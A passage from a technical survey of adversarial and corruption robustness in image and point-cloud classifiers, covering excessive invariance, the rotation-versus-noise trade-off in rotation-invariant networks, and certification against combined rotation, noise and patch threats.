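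The network agreed with the human labels on 60% of the pictures altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the old label even for pictures whose correct label had changed. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 is too large for this task. Patches raise the same problem, since an attacker could paste a printed 8 over the 3 on a 30 km/h sign.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that networks trained for ℓp robustness are more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter an image's true class but not the network's prediction. Ordinary training also produces some of this invariance. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues could alter the class-specific content of almost any ImageNet image without changing the network's hidden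 activations.

### Rotation and noise in point clouds

The trade-off appears in rotation-invariant point cloud networks even when the noise is random rather than chosen by an attacker. In *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?*, Chowdhury, Pratamasunu and Fukui (2027) compared ten architectures on five datasets, two of computer-designed objects and three of scans. They measured drift, or how much further a network's internal description of an object moves from the original under a severe change than under a mild one.

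Three of the networks were rotation-invariant: RIConv and its successors RIConv++ and RISurConv. They had the least drift under rotation apart from two equivariant networks, which were just as exact. For RIConv it was indistinguishable from zero, compared with 0.024 to 0.259 for the ordinary networks when ModelNet40 objects turned about the vertical axis. But the three ranked among the worst for noise on four of the five datasets:

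| Drift under noise | PointNet | DGCNN | PointNet++ | RIConv | RIConv++ | RISurConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | 0.143 | 0.105 | 0.454 | 0.447 | 0.537 | 0.529 |
| ShapeNet | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.333 | 0.582 | 0.561 | 0.671 |
| ABO | 0.268 | 0.230 | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.673 | 0.764 |
| ScanObjectNN | 0.485 | 0.367 | 0.844 | 0.712 | 0.774 | 0.744 |
| S3DIS | 0.763 | 0.583 | 0.880 | 0.655 | 0.752 | 0.836 |

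Chowdhury and colleagues attribute the invariant networks' fragility to the local axes these networks use to measure each point's neighbours. If two points are 0.05 apart and noise moves one sideways by 0.05, its coordinates barely change, but its direction from the other point turns by 45°.

Retraining removed much of the difference. The researchers retrained every network to give similar descriptions of an object and its rotated, noisy and partly hidden versions. RIConv++ and the ordinary network PointMLP then tied at 82.3% accuracy on a separate set of 15 corruptions. The gains were large only for objects with missing surfaces, at 10 to 13 percentage points, and retraining didn't help against added background points.

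Ordinary networks also became less accurate under noise when they learned to handle rotation. When the researchers widened the range of rotations in training, DGCNN's accuracy under the strongest noise fell from 87.3% to 72.0%. Kamath and colleagues had found the same pattern with images.

### Covering two threats at once

Training against several threats gives no guarantee, and it usually leaves a network somewhat less robust to each threat than training against that threat alone. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) found that its best combined method did worse than specialised networks in all but one setting. A certificate can cover two changes only if its proof accounts for both together, and several existing proofs can be extended to do this.

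Rotation and noise are the easiest pair to certify together. The smoothing method of Li and colleagues already certifies an ℓ₂ radius at each sampled angle. If that radius is 0.64 at every sample and every rotated image in between is within 0.24 of a sampled one, then noise of up to 0.40 added to the rotated image is also certified. This takes no extra computation, but the defender has to sample the angles closely enough to leave some of the radius unused.

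Schuchardt and colleagues showed that the ℓ₂ certificate of an exactly invariant network covers every pose, so the network avoids the sampling. The point cloud benchmark suggests that this approach will have a different drawback, because smoothing adds noise to every point and invariant networks handle noise badly unless they train on it.

Bound-based verifiers can include both changes in the same calculation, as Yang and colleagues did for small rotations combined with changes of scale, contrast and brightness.

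Double masking can guarantee robustness to a patch combined with faint noise if the classifier is certified against that noise on every masked image. When a mask hides the patch, the result differs from the clean masked image only by the noise, so the classifier still gives the right label and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

With 36 masks, this requires 666 noise certificates per picture. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for one ImageNet certificate, so 666 would take about 20 hours. Their 0.1% chance of error per certificate could also add up to 67% across all 666, so each certificate would need a much lower error limit.

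Interval bounds would be faster and deterministic, but the large CROWN-IBP networks certified only 46.1% of unmasked CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. Requiring a noise certificate under every pair of masks would probably lower that figure considerably.
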